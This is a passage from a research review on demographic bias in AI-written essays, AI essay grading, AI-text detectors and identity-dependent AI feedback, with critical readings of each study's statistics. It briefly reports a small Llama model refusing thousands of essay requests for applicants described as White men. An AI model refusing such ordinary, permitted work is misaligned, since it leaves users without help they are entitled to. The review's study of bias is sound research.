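Everyone in the public sample was Latinx, so its comparisons cannot separate class from ethnicity very well. The California towns typical of the public applicants' average connectedness were 40 to 54% Hispanic, compared with 13 to 19% for those typical of the twins. A formula trained on these essays may count differences in how much Spanish people speak at home, or in how long ago their families immigrated, as differences in connectedness. It might weight the same features differently in essays by White or Asian Californians.

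Alvero et al. cite earlier work finding that about 20% of all University of California applicants put some Spanish in their essays. The generated essays contained none, so an applicant reading them would see no sign that including Spanish is normal. The prompts did not identify the writer as Latinx, however, so the absence shows what the models write by default rather than what they can write. The models would presumably have included a line of Spanish if asked. Alvero et al. make a similar point, and add that students would find it harder to know which features of style to ask for.

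The private sample included engineering applicants of every ethnicity, and the twins there still leaned toward families with college degrees, so the Latinx sample cannot fully explain the pattern. But engineering applicants to a very selective university are not typical students either.

### Telling the model who is writing

*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling a model about a person makes its text sound more like that person's writing. The study used 30,000 people who had applied to a selective university's engineering school between 2019–20 and 2022–23. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each wrote two essays per applicant. One prompt contained only the instructions and the question that the applicant had answered. The other added a first-person description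 of the applicant's sex, race, location and whether their parents had college degrees.

The smallest Llama model refused to write 4,256 essays when the prompt described the applicant as a White man, often on the grounds that it was not human and could not help with essays. The team left this model out of several analyses.

Instead of LIWC, Lee and colleagues used an existing language model, T5, to turn each essay into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Essays with similar content and wording get similar lists. They also ran a simpler analysis based on which words each essay contained. A basic classifier trained on either kind of data could tell human essays from generated ones almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.998 and 0.999. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's flags that are correct with the share of the target essays it flags, and a perfect score is 1.) Adding the identity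 facts did not make the generated essays harder to detect.

Essays generated with and without an identity in the prompt were harder to tell apart, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.87. The most useful clues were words like "Asian", "California" and "college-educated", which came almost directly from the prompt. One GPT-4o essay for an Asian applicant from South Carolina began with the applicant's town and heritage, then continued, "I often felt like a bridge between two cultures." The style barely changed when an identity was added. Both kinds of essay used "challenge", "journey" and "resilience" more than the applicants did, and "year", "still" and "friend" less.

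The cosine similarities between embeddings give the same picture:

| Pair of essays | Average similarity, by demographic group |
|---|---|
| Two applicants with similar backgrounds, same question | 0.882 to 0.889 |
| An applicant and a model | 0.852 to 0.863 |
| A model with identity facts and the same model without them | 0.952 to 0.957 |

Stating the applicant's identity made the essays slightly less like those of real applicants for White, Asian, Latino and Native American or Pacific Islander applicants. It made them slightly more similar for Black applicants and for first-generation students (those whose parents have no college degree). Even so, the essays for first-generation students were further from the real ones than those for students with college-educated parents, and Black applicants had the largest gap of any racial group. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's essays became more like the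 real ones for every racial group. All of these changes were tiny. Most comparisons used tens of thousands of pairs, so a difference can be statistically significant and still be far too small for a reader to notice.

The mismatch is probably a failure of both the models and the prompt. Four facts about a person give a model very little information about how she writes and none about what she would choose to write about. Embeddings reflect topic as well as style, so if the model makes up a robotics club and the applicant wrote about her brother, the similarity falls no matter whom the model was imitating. Lee and colleagues point out that a student might instead paste in samples of her own writing, but they did not test this. Their result does count against the hope that knowing a writer's race and family background is enough for a model to find the right voice.

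### Closest to a group, but not close

These results pose a problem for the earlier study's main claim. If a simple program can separate generated essays from human ones almost without error, the generated essays don't closely resemble those of any group, privileged or not. One group's essays can be more similar to the generated ones than another group's are and still be very different from them. Alvero et al. accept this, writing that the models' style does not represent any particular group and that, on single features, people and models differed more than groups of applicants did from one another.

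In Lee and colleagues' study, two applicants' essays scored about 0.03 higher in similarity than an applicant's essay and a model's. The similarity between applicants' and models' essays varied by only 0.011 across demographic groups. By this rough comparison, whether a person or a model wrote an essay made about three times as much difference to similarity as the applicant's demographic group.

Even so, the default essays from all the models were closer to those of applicants with college-educated parents than to those of first-generation students. They were also closer to the essays of Asian and White applicants than to those of Black applicants, and in most models slightly closer to men's essays than to women's. Part of this may be an artifact, because applicants with college-educated parents also write more like one another, and a bland, average essay will be closer to a group of similar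 essays than to a more varied group. That cannot explain the result for sex, since women's essays were more alike than men's.

A demographic lean in generated text matters for a student who uses it, even if nobody would mistake the text for a classmate's. A first-generation student who replaces her draft with a generated one probably moves further from her own style than a classmate with two professional parents does. The difference on any one feature may be small, but small differences add up over a whole essay. Sounding more privileged doesn't necessarily give her an advantage. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that applicants with AI-written essays had lower admission rates than similar applicants without them.

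### Repeats on other models and other kinds of writing

The study that comes closest to repeating the original is *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (Alvero, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained classifiers on the LIWC features of essays by 59,723 University of California applicants to predict each writer's parental education, type of high school and grades, then used the classifiers to label essays generated by four models. About half of the real applicants had a college-educated parent, but the classifiers gave that label to between 74% and 90% of the generated essays. They labelled between 61% and 95% of the generated essays as written by private-school students, who made up 14% of the real applicants.

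The GPT essays came from an earlier study. The set labelled GPT-4o contains 10,143 essays, exactly as many as GPT-4 wrote for the public questions in 2024, so the two sets are probably the same. The only new material is 1,000 documents each from Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small, both small models even at the time.

The classifiers were also weak. The one for parents' education was right 70.5% of the time and the one for school type 63.2%, whereas guessing "public school" every time would have been right for 86% of the real applicants. The classifiers also attributed 85% of GPT-3.5's essays and 93% of Claude's to applicants with below-median grade point averages. This mixture of private schooling, college-educated parents and low grades would be unexpected if the models wrote like a privileged group of applicants. It makes more sense if the essays are unlike anything the classifiers learned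 from, so that each classifier extrapolates in its own direction. The repeat extends the lean toward educated families to two more companies' models, but it has the same weakness as the regression.

Outside admissions, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on social media text in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* They gathered Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities that discuss poverty and frugality, and from communities devoted to expensive hobbies such as golf and sailing. They gave each model the first 25 words of a text to complete, then compared its completion with the real ending on 94 features.

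The models adjusted their style only a little, and asking them to match the style of the opening made almost no difference. Telling them the writer's socioeconomic status (SES) had more effect, but they often exaggerated the differences between groups. The real upper-SES Reddit posts used slightly longer words than the lower-SES ones. When told the writer's SES, all four models widened this gap, using shorter words than the real posts for lower-SES writers and longer words than the real posts for upper-SES writers. Mistral's and Qwen's models reversed some differences. For instance, they wrote longer posts for upper-SES writers, although the real upper-SES posts were shorter than the lower-SES ones.

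Bassignana and colleagues also report that models imitate upper-SES style better, but this is their weakest finding. It comes from a side test of one model, Google's Gemma, on Reddit posts only, and the advantage appeared when the model was given 80 words of the original. Their measure of SES is also rough, since many people who sail are not rich. The two sets of Reddit posts differed by only about a seventh of a school grade on a standard readability formula, so a model that wrote the same way for both would not have been far off in readability.

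Studies of imitation suggest that newer models can get closer to human writing, at least when they have a particular person to copy. In *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet imitated Barack Obama, among others. Their median scores on LIWC's "Authentic" measure, which is meant to capture how personal and unguarded a text sounds, were between 3.1 and 8.4, well below Obama's 19.3. But Gemini matched his readability. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), more recent models imitated people who write reviews. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews were closest to the human ones, with a fair amount of overlap, followed by Claude Opus's. Those from GPT 5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were further away. This ranking is only suggestive, because it comes from two-dimensional maps of the texts, which can distort distances. Neither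 study compared social groups.

Default text from the newest models is still easy to recognize. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that three models from late 2026 identified almost perfectly whether a text came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They described GPT text as hedged and full of aphorisms, Claude text as dryly witty with quiet endings, and Gemini text as heavy with adjectives. Styles this different may not all be closest to the writing of the same students. Among the older models, the share of essays labelled as private-school ranged from 61% for Claude 3 Haiku to 95% for GPT-3.5. None of the newer studies repeated the comparison with applicants' family backgrounds, and none used ordinary school assignments such as lab reports or essays on a novel. The older evidence makes it reasonable to guess that the models students use in late 2026 also write more like students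 from educated families, but the size of any such effect is unknown.

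## How essays are judged once students write with AI

At one selective American university, low-income applicants seem to rely on AI more heavily than other applicants, and heavy use is associated with a larger drop in the odds of admission for them than for others. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, found this in 81,663 applications to the university's engineering school between 2019–20 and 2023–24. They counted applicants as low-income if they had a fee waiver, which requires documented financial need. There are good reasons to doubt that AI use explains much of the association with admission.

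### Estimating AI use from word choice

The team had no record of who used AI, so they estimated it from the words in each essay. For comparison they used essays from earlier cycles, when AI use was rare, and essays that GPT-4o wrote in answer to the same kinds of question. Some words are more frequent in one collection than in the other. If P is a word's frequency in the human essays and Q its frequency in the generated ones, its expected frequency in an essay of which a share α is generated is

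(1 − α) · P + α · Q.

Suppose "resilience" appears once per 1,000 words in human essays and five times per 1,000 in generated ones (invented numbers). A rate of two per 1,000 then points to α = 0.25, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. One word is weak evidence, so the program combines evidence from the whole essay in roughly this way and picks the α that fits best.

Estimates like this are more reliable for averages than for individual essays. The original method measured whole collections of documents, and Lee, Borchers and colleagues adapted it to single essays of at most 650 words. The adapted method attributed 3 to 5% of the average essay to AI even in the cycles when hardly any applicant could have used ChatGPT. The generated essays also came from GPT-4o, which became available in ChatGPT in May 2024, after the last of these applicants had applied. Any chatbots the applicants used were older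 and may have written differently.

In 2023–24, the first full cycle after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of applicants in each income group had an estimated AI share of zero. The average was 10.2% for low-income applicants and 8.0% for the others, a small difference (d = 0.15). It came mostly from applicants with estimates above 13%, who made up 22.7% of the low-income group and 18.7% of the others. The team calls this high use, although 13% of a 600-word essay is fewer than 80 words. They suggest that low-income applicants use AI in place of the tutors and essay coaches that richer families pay for, which is plausible.

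### AI use and the odds of admission

The team then fitted a logistic regression to the 2023–24 applications to predict the odds of a favourable decision, meaning admission, conditional admission or a place on the waiting list. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) Holding constant grades, test scores, sex, type of school and a few other traits, an estimated AI share of α multiplies the odds by exp(−1.95 · α) for low-income applicants and by exp(−0.92 · α) for the others. At the high-use threshold of 0.13, the odds are about 22% lower for a low-income applicant and 11% lower for anyone else, compared with a similar applicant whose essay showed no AI use.

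The penalty looks twice as large for low-income applicants partly because it is measured in odds. Only 12.3% of them got a favourable decision, compared with 26.3% of the others. Starting from those averages, the chance of success falls by similar amounts, about 2.5 percentage points for low-income applicants and 2.3 for the others. The loss is still proportionally larger for low-income applicants, at about 20% of their chance of success compared with 9% for the others. The estimated difference between the groups is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 22% for the extra reduction in low-income applicants' odds at this threshold.

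These results don't show that admissions officers penalized applicants for using AI, because the officers never saw the estimates of AI use. A vague essay about growing through challenges might get a high estimate even if the applicant wrote it without AI, because GPT-4o writes that way too. The vagueness would also be a good reason for a low rating. Fitting the same regression to essays from 2020, before ChatGPT was released, would show how much of the association comes from this kind of writing. Applicants who use AI may also be weaker in ways that grades and test scores don't measure, or may have applied in a hurry.

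Lee, Borchers and colleagues suggest that readers may distrust polished prose when the rest of a low-income applicant's file doesn't match it, or that low-income students may produce AI text that is easier to recognize. They could not test either idea. Adding measures of length, vocabulary and complexity to the regression shrank the extra penalty by only 7%.

The team also compared the income groups over time and found that the gap in favourable decisions grew from 10.7 percentage points in the earlier cycles to 14.0 in 2023–24. Attributing the increase to AI assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups' chances would have moved in step without it, but they had not moved in step before. In comparisons of consecutive cycles that held qualifications constant, low-income applicants' relative chances fell significantly only between 2021–22 and 2022–23. The regular deadline for 2022–23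 was a month after ChatGPT's release. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, when estimated AI use rose sharply, the adjusted gap hardly changed.

The earlier drop more likely came from the end of pandemic policies that had made test scores optional, as the paper's appendix suggests. The main text nevertheless says that heavier use and larger penalties helped widen the gap. The appendix doesn't support that claim, although it can't rule out a penalty that some other change offset.

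### Whether students' own writing becomes more alike

In 2020, low-income applicants used shorter words than other applicants, and their writing was easier to read. By 2024 these differences had mostly disappeared, mainly because low-income applicants' writing had changed more. The differences had been shrinking before ChatGPT and shrank faster after 2023, so AI is probably one cause among several.

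Homogenization means that individual essays become more alike, and two groups can reach the same average without that happening. Among applicants with some detectable AI use in 2023–24, the average word was 4.7 letters long in both income groups, but word length varied more from essay to essay among low-income applicants. Their essays were also about 20 words shorter and had a slightly less varied vocabulary. The admissions data are therefore better evidence of shrinking class differences in a few surface features than of a general loss of variety.

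A randomized experiment gives more direct evidence of homogenization. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: three about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly chose who would get suggestions from GPT-4o. These appeared in grey when the writer paused, and the writer could accept them by pressing one key. Common suggestions included "is pizza because" for the food question and "is christmas because" for the festival one.

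The researchers used embeddings to compare texts on the same question. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Texts by people from the same country also became more similar, but by less. The result is less certain than its tiny p-value implies. The test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, but only 118 people wrote them, so one unusual writer affects roughly a hundred pairs.

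A rise in similarity between Indian and American writing could mean that Indians moved toward American style, Americans toward Indian style, or both toward GPT-4o's. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Indians moved toward American style, and report that Indians who had suggestions described their own food and festivals more as a Westerner would. About 53% of the characters in Indians' texts came from the model's suggestions, compared with 42% for Americans. The most likely explanation is that both groups moved toward the model's style and that Indians started further from it.

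The participants were crowd workers rather than students, and each text had to be only 50 words long. The similarity scores also reflect changes of subject, as when an Indian writer accepts the suggestion "pizza". A student writing about photosynthesis would lose less this way than one writing about her family's holidays. Suggestions appeared at nearly every pause, so the experiment may also overstate the effect on a student who asks a chatbot for help once or twice.

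### Models that penalize style

Models now mark some of these essays. A model could mark groups unequally because it identifies the writer's group, or only because it responds to habits of language that are more common in some groups.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the reaction to language by changing only the style of an answer. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer in three ways: with grammar mistakes, in slang, and with phrasing meant to sound non-native. One non-native math answer contains the phrase "2x is becoming 8". Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 marked all the versions on a 10-point scale, under instructions to ignore style. The essays still lost marks:

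| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slang | 1.90 points | 1.20 points |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 points | 0.90 points |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 points | 0.30 points |

Marks in mathematics and programming hardly changed, presumably because a model can check an answer such as x = 4 however the student words it. The only statistically significant penalty in either subject was the 0.40 points that Qwen deducted for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

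The paper reports effect sizes as high as d = 4.25. Cohen's d normally divides a difference by the spread between students, and 4.25 would be extremely large on that scale. The paper's numbers fit a calculation that divides by the spread of the penalties instead, so a large d means only that the model took a similar amount off every essay. For example, Qwen's penalty for non-native phrasing has d = 2.92, which works out to one point off 18 of the 20 essays and nothing off the other two.

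Consistency matters for fairness because a student who always writes this way would lose the point every time. But the researchers invented the answers, altered them and set the reference marks themselves. A sum can easily be put into slang without losing anything, but an argument can become less clear, and then it deserves a lower mark for content. Real students who write informally may also organize an essay differently from someone who translates a formal one into slang. The experiment is good evidence that these two models react to style, but weaker evidence of how many marks real students lose.

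### First language and TOEFL marks

Real essays avoid the problem of invented answers, but they make it harder to separate bias from differences in skill. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 480 marked TOEFL essays and then had it mark 12,100 others. Native speakers of 11 different languages wrote those 12,100 essays in 2006–07, with 1,100 per language. The model gave scores up to 5 in half-point steps, but the human marks were available only as bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5). The model's score fell in the same band as the human mark for 78% of essays and was off by two bands for only two essays.

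Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The average gap was about 0.2 points in the low band and 0.3 in the other two. A gap of this size can move an essay near the edge of a band into a different one. Of the essays that human raters put in the high band, the model also put 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. Of the essays that raters put in the low band, it moved up about half of those by speakers of the European languages, but only a third of those by speakers of the East Asian languages.

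The mix of languages in the fine-tuning essays doesn't explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of them (56 and 52), but the model marked Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed's two remaining explanations are that the model may react to features of East Asian writers' English that the test is not meant to measure, or that the European writers may really have been better within each band. The high band covers scores of 4 and 5, and German speakers, who reached it with 61% of their essays, probably wrote more 5s than Japanese speakers, who reached it with 17%.

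The share of essays in each band allows a rough check of the second explanation. If the human scores in each region follow a bell curve, its average and spread can be chosen to match the region's band shares. This gives averages of about 3.6 for the European writers and 3.1 for the East Asian writers. The same curves give each region's expected average within each band, and so the expected gap between the regions there.

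That gap is too small because human marks, like all marks, contain errors. A medium mark is more likely to be too low for the essay's quality if the writer comes from a strong group. Suppose that 80% of the variation in human marks reflects real quality. The best estimate of an essay's quality is then 0.8 times its mark plus 0.2 times its group's average. Within every band, the estimates for the two regions therefore differ by a fifth of the half-point difference between the regions, or 0.1 points.

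| Band | Gap in the model's scores | Expected gap if human marks are exact | Expected gap if 80% of their variation is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Assuming 80% of the variation is real, real differences in proficiency explain about half of the gap in the low and medium bands and nearly three-quarters of it in the high band. If only 60% were real, they would explain almost the whole gap in the low and high bands and three-quarters of it in the medium band.

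The results for single languages also suggest real differences in essay quality. Across the 11 languages, how far the model marks speakers up or down has a correlation of 0.94 with the share of their essays that human raters put in the high band. Hindi speakers had the second-highest share and the model marked them well up, while it marked Italian speakers almost exactly at the average for their band. A preference for European habits of writing would not produce that order. The model may still penalize features that are common among weaker groups but irrelevant to the test, and the human raters may have had biases of their own. Gayed cites an earlier study in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers, but its essays came from the same collection, so the same objection applies. The original half-point human scores would resolve much of this uncertainty, but the public collection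 omits them. Without them, the study is weak evidence that the model is unfair to East Asian writers.

### Race and the top of the scale

FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* reports that GPT-4o scored students' essays lower than human raters did, and that the gap was largest for Asian American students. ETS researchers Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang had the model mark 13,121 argumentative essays that American students in grades 8 to 12 had written before ChatGPT existed. The model used the same six-point guide as the human raters, and neither knew the students' race. GPT-4o's average score was 2.8, and the human average was 3.7. For Asian American students the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a difference of about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic students.

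This could happen without any reaction to how Asian American students write. By the human marks, they were the strongest writers in the collection, and GPT-4o was especially stingy at the top of the scale. Human raters gave 732 essays a 6, and the model gave three. A marker that squeezes scores together takes the most from whichever group scores highest. If GPT-4o's mark rose by two-thirds of a point for every extra point from the humans, whoever the writer was, then a group with a human average of 4.3 would get

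2.8 + ⅔ × (4.3 − 3.7) = 3.2,

which is what Asian American students got. Comparing students whose essays received the same human mark would be a better test for bias, although errors in the human marks would complicate it in the same way as with the TOEFL essays.

Even if compression explains the whole difference, strong writers lose marks they earned, and in this collection Asian American students would lose more than others on average. Calibration may partly help. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes a test in which ChatGPT was given a sample essay for each score and the share of essays that had received that score. It then showed little demographic bias, though its marks still bunched near the middle.

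Earlier systems sometimes erred in the opposite direction. FutureEd mentions a 2012 study in which e-rater, an older ETS program, tended to score TOEFL essays from China, Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than human raters did. One possible reason is that some students had memorized well-built paragraphs that human raters recognized as off topic but the program did not detect. Whether AI marking is biased for or against Asian students therefore depends on the program, the test and the students.

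### Whether a model knows who is writing

A model would need some idea of a student's race to discriminate on it directly, and essays seem to give it little evidence. Badola, Zhang and Li found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that language models struggled to predict a writer's race from samples of their writing.

First language should leave clearer traces in an essay, but the evidence that a model detects them is weak. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave GPT-4o 5,592 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. In separate sessions, it guessed the writer's first-language background, guessed the writer's sex and marked the essay. It answered the language question for almost every essay and was right 82% of the time, averaged over six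 essay topics. However, about 90% of the writers were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been more accurate. GPT-4o beat that rule on only one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native.

Among students whose language background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its marking errors were about 0.2 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones, on a six-point scale. Among the other students, its errors were slightly smaller for non-native writers. Yang and colleagues treat this as a link between recognizing students' language background and marking them less fairly. A simpler explanation is that the essays GPT-4o recognized as non-native had the most obvious language errors, and that such essays are harder to mark. The guess and the mark came from separate sessions, so the guess could not have influenced the mark. GPT-4o guessed the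 writer's sex on only 8% of essays, and the differences in marking between the sexes were close to zero.

All these marking studies used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Newer models may follow a marking guide more closely, but this needs to be tested on real essays with reliable human marks.

### Detectors and non-native writers

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay may run it through an AI detector, and a false alarm can get an honest student into trouble. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven widely used detectors on human-written essays. The detectors labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders.

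The likely reason is perplexity, a measure of how predictable a language model finds a text. If the model gives the i-th of n tokens the probability p_i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i).

If every token in a text had a probability of 0.5, the text's perplexity would be 2; at 0.1, it would be 10. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly pick likely tokens. Writing by people with a small English vocabulary also tends to have low perplexity. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the word choice in the eighth-graders' essays, the detectors flagged more. At that time, a non-native student could lower her risk of a false accusation by letting ChatGPT rewrite her essay.

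That experiment provides little evidence about current products. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, later reported that the tool flagged non-native writers significantly more often only in texts of under 300 words, below the minimum length the company recommends. Turnitin was assessing its own product, so an independent test would be more convincing. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which cites Turnitin's report, also mentions anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking autistic writers' style for AI.

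AI detectors can differ in which group they score higher. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* describes a test of three detectors on research abstracts that people had written and newer chatbots had improved. GPTZero gave an average AI score of 45% to abstracts by non-native authors and 31% to those by native authors, while ZeroGPT and DetectGPT scored native authors slightly higher. AI had worked on every abstract, so these scores were not false alarms, and they varied so much within each group that chance may explain part of the gap. But a reader who relied on GPTZero could wrongly conclude that non-native authors had used AI more.

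False alarm rates varied widely between detectors in the largest recent test, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026). The study ran 13 research detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an English editing company, where one of the three authors works. It counted every AI label on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as a false alarm. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1% of these manuscripts, three flagged between 17 and 25%, and six flagged 88% or more. Those six included four that relied on simple statistics of word predictability, which flagged nearly all of the manuscripts.

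The company's records also included each manuscript after a native speaker had edited it, so Park and colleagues could compare versions with the same author and content but different English. Editing lowered the false alarm rate of a detector called MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%, which suggests that non-native phrasing does not always cause the false alarms. The study included no manuscripts by native authors, so it cannot measure a gap between the two groups. It also used academic texts rather than school essays and did not test the commercial detectors that schools buy.

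Differences this large would matter a great deal in a school. Suppose non-native students hand in 1,000 essays, 120 of them written by a chatbot. A detector that catches 90% of the generated essays would correctly flag 108. If it also wrongly flags 25% of the essays students wrote themselves, that adds 220, about two-thirds of all the essays flagged. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would wrongly flag four or five. A low false-alarm rate is not enough to recommend a detector, though, because a program that labels every essay human would have a rate of zero and catch no generated essays.

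## Feedback, explanations and advice that change with the student's description

Most models that researchers have tested write differently when a prompt states who the student is. They may use a warmer tone or shorter sentences, or recommend a less ambitious degree. The size of the change depends on the model, the label given to the student and what else the prompt says about them. The evidence is most detailed for comments on essays.

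### The same essays under twelve labels

Tan and colleagues used 300 essays in which students wrote to their principal about whether to require community service, and 300 in which students argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. Each of the four models commented on every essay once with no description of the writer and once with each of 12 labels: Black, Hispanic, Asian, White, female, male, English language learner, learning-disabled, below or above the class's academic standards, and unmotivated or motivated. This produced 31,200 sets of comments, so the team used a program to look for words that were more common under one label than under another.

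The program calculates a log-odds ratio for each word. Suppose a word appears a times among the A words of comments to Black students and b times among the B words of comments to White students. Rare words give erratic ratios, so the method first adds a small number c to both counts and C to both totals, in proportion to how common the word is in the two sets together. Then

δ = ln[(a + c) / (A + C − a − c)] − ln[(b + c) / (B + C − b − c)],

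z = δ / √(1/(a + c) + 1/(b + c)).

The z-score measures how large the difference is compared with what chance would produce. In an invented example, two sets of text have 100,000 words each, and C = 20,000. A word that appears 60 times in one set and 20 times in the other has a z of about 4. A word that appears three times in one set and once in the other has the same ratio but a z of only 0.9, so chance could easily explain the difference.

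The team kept words with a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 that appeared at least 30 times. Because about one word in 20 would pass that z threshold by chance, they kept only those that passed for more than one model. They also dropped words about the topic, such as "alien", and merged near-synonyms. They took the 20 words with the highest z-scores as the typical vocabulary for each label.

The table gives some of these words and the share of all words that came from each list of 20, leaving out topic words and very common words such as "the". Each figure for labelled comments is the average for unlabelled comments plus the team's regression estimate.

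| Label | Some typical words | No label | With the label | With the contrasting label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below standards | should, correct, error, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% (above standards) |
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense, formal | 4.9% | 8.7% | none tested |
| Learning disability | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | 3.3% | 6.6% | none tested |
| Black | experience, powerful, personal, our | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% (White) |
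| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% (White) |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic, polished | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% (White) |
| Female | love, feel, empathy, respectful | 6.1% | 6.7% | 5.7% (male) |
| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting, love | 5.8% | 10.1% | 6.8% (motivated) |

Some of the comments behind these numbers are crude. GPT-4o advised a student labelled Asian to capitalize "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail." GPT-3.5 told a girl that volunteering could "benefit girls like us" and suggested that a Black student write about "young Black leaders". Other comments would look normal in a classroom, such as a suggestion that a student with a learning disability split a long sentence in two. High achievers got more comments like "You raise a compelling argument", followed by an invitation to take the idea further.

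Words such as "evidence" and "claim" were less common in comments to English learners and to Black, Hispanic and Asian students than in the comparison comments. Tan and colleagues conclude that these students, along with girls and students labelled unmotivated or learning-disabled, got more praise and less useful criticism. They also write that the models assumed Black students had limited English, but their own word lists contradict this. "Spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were less common in comments to Black students than in comments to White students, and the claim fits English learners and Hispanic students much better.

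When the student had no label, the comments were closer to those for students labeled weak than to those for students labeled strong. Tan told The Hechinger Report that this default feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections.

### How much of the rise is built in

The increases in the table are partly a product of the method. The team picked 20 words because they were common in the comments with a given label, then measured how common those words were in the same comments. If someone flips 1,000 fair coins 100 times each, the 20 coins with the most heads will average about 62% heads. Flipping those 20 again would give about 50%. Picking the words from half of the essays and counting them in the other half would avoid this inflation.

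With this many comments, the inflation is probably small compared with the rise for English learners. It matters more for girls, whose typical words rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Some of the results avoid this problem. Labelling a student White raised the frequency of words typical of comments to Black students from 1.0% to 1.4%, even though the team had picked words that were rarer in comments to White students. Mentioning any race therefore seems to bring some talk of identity into the feedback. The team also counted the same words in new comments generated with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of labels. Names associated with Black Americans raised the frequency of words typical of comments to Black students, but names had smaller, less consistent and noisier effects than labels.

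The top words for race and sex also depend on the essay topic. When the team analyzed the two topics separately, the top words overlapped between them by 63 to 72% for learning needs and motivation, but by only 24 to 38% for race and sex. Near-synonyms explain some of the mismatch. But a letter about community service also gives a model more opportunity to mention family or leadership than an essay about a hill on Mars does. Other assignments might produce different stereotypes or hardly any.

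Counting words is also an indirect way to measure criticism, because a comment can ask for proof without using the word "evidence". Words typical of the comments to students described as unmotivated include "why", "specific" and "explain", so these cheerful comments apparently still asked for better arguments. A more direct test would be to have teachers count the substantive suggestions in each comment without seeing the student's label.

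The experiment is strong evidence that explicit labels change the wording of feedback from these four models, but weaker evidence that some students get less help. The labels often had about ten times the effect of the writers' real characteristics, which suggests that the models responded mostly to the labels in the prompt rather than to clues in the essays.

### Gender in newer models

Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, ran a similar test of gender on six models, some of them newer. They used 600 student essays and told each model that the writer was John at a boys' school, Emily at a girls' school or Alex at a mixed school. They turned the feedback into embeddings and measured the distance between the versions.

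The difference between John's and Emily's feedback was large for Llama 3 8B (d = 1.19), medium for GPT-4o mini (0.62) and small for GPT-5 mini (0.20). Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no difference. Du and colleagues also report that feedback for boys left them more choice about how to revise, while feedback for girls was more directive. The embeddings can't establish that because they change with any change in wording, so comments that begin with "Emily" and "John" have different embeddings even if the advice is the same.

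In a second experiment, the prompt gave no information about the writer. Du and colleagues changed words for men to words for women in 300 essays, such as "cowboys" to "cowgirls", and feedback from all six models shifted slightly (d between 0.26 and 0.29). Changing female words to male ones in 300 other essays had no clear effect. They interpret this asymmetry as gender bias, but feedback often quotes the essay, so a changed word can reappear in the comment. The two sets of essays may also have differed in how many words needed changing.

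### Tutoring and special-education plans

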